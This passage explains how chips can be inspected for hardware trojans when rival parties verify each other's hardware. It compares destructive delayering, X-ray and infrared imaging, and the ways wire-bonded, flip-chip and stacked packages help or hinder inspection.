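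A detailed examination usually destroys the chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum post on the Flashbots site, raises the question of how anyone could then confirm what an inspector reported finding, or rule out that the inspector had invented it. One suggestion is to stop partway and keep the rest of the chip as evidence, but the parties would need a way to prove which chip the remains came from. Rivals inspecting each other's national lines would have a motive to make false accusations. It would probably be safer for both to be in the laboratory throughout the examination, and to keep other chips from the same wafer for a second examination.

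### Whether simple packages are easier to inspect

An inspector has less to check in a package with one die than in one with several. A leadframe package should contain a die, a frame, wires and resin, so a second die or other unexpected component would stand out. An accelerator package contains stacks of memory dies that hide one another, and its interposer or bridges could contain circuits as well as wiring. Rekhi and colleagues have not yet extended their analysis to packages with stacked dies, though NIST plans to.

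Inspectors can use three main methods. X-rays show the wires and the outline of the die through the resin, but ordinary X-ray machines cannot read the circuits. Infrared light passes through silicon. In a technique called IRIS (infra-red, in situ), the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has used this light and a modified camera to photograph a chip through its back while the chip is still on its circuit board. The images show the size and arrangement of large blocks such as memories, but not individual transistors at 28 nanometres, and they would miss a change to the dopants. For finer detail, a laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time and scans each with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues note that using a separate copy of the chip for each layer can speed this up.

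The simplest package to make, the wire-bonded one, is poorly suited to infrared inspection. The die usually sits face up on an opaque metal pad that blocks the view from behind, while resin and the chip's own wiring block it from the front. The back of a flip chip, however, is often exposed or covered only by a heat sink, and many wafer-level packages also leave the back of the die bare.

A state that packages wire-bonded chips at home can get around this for its own purposes by photographing the bare dies before it glues them down. The photographs would not satisfy a rival, which could not know that the same dies went into the packages. That limit may not matter much for a chip that only its owner relies on, such as one that signs the verifier's own power readings. But a prover that has to accept a rival's chip in its data centre might insist on being able to inspect the inside. The verifier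 might then choose flip chip, even for a slow chip that needs only a few wires, and give up the easiest kind of home assembly.
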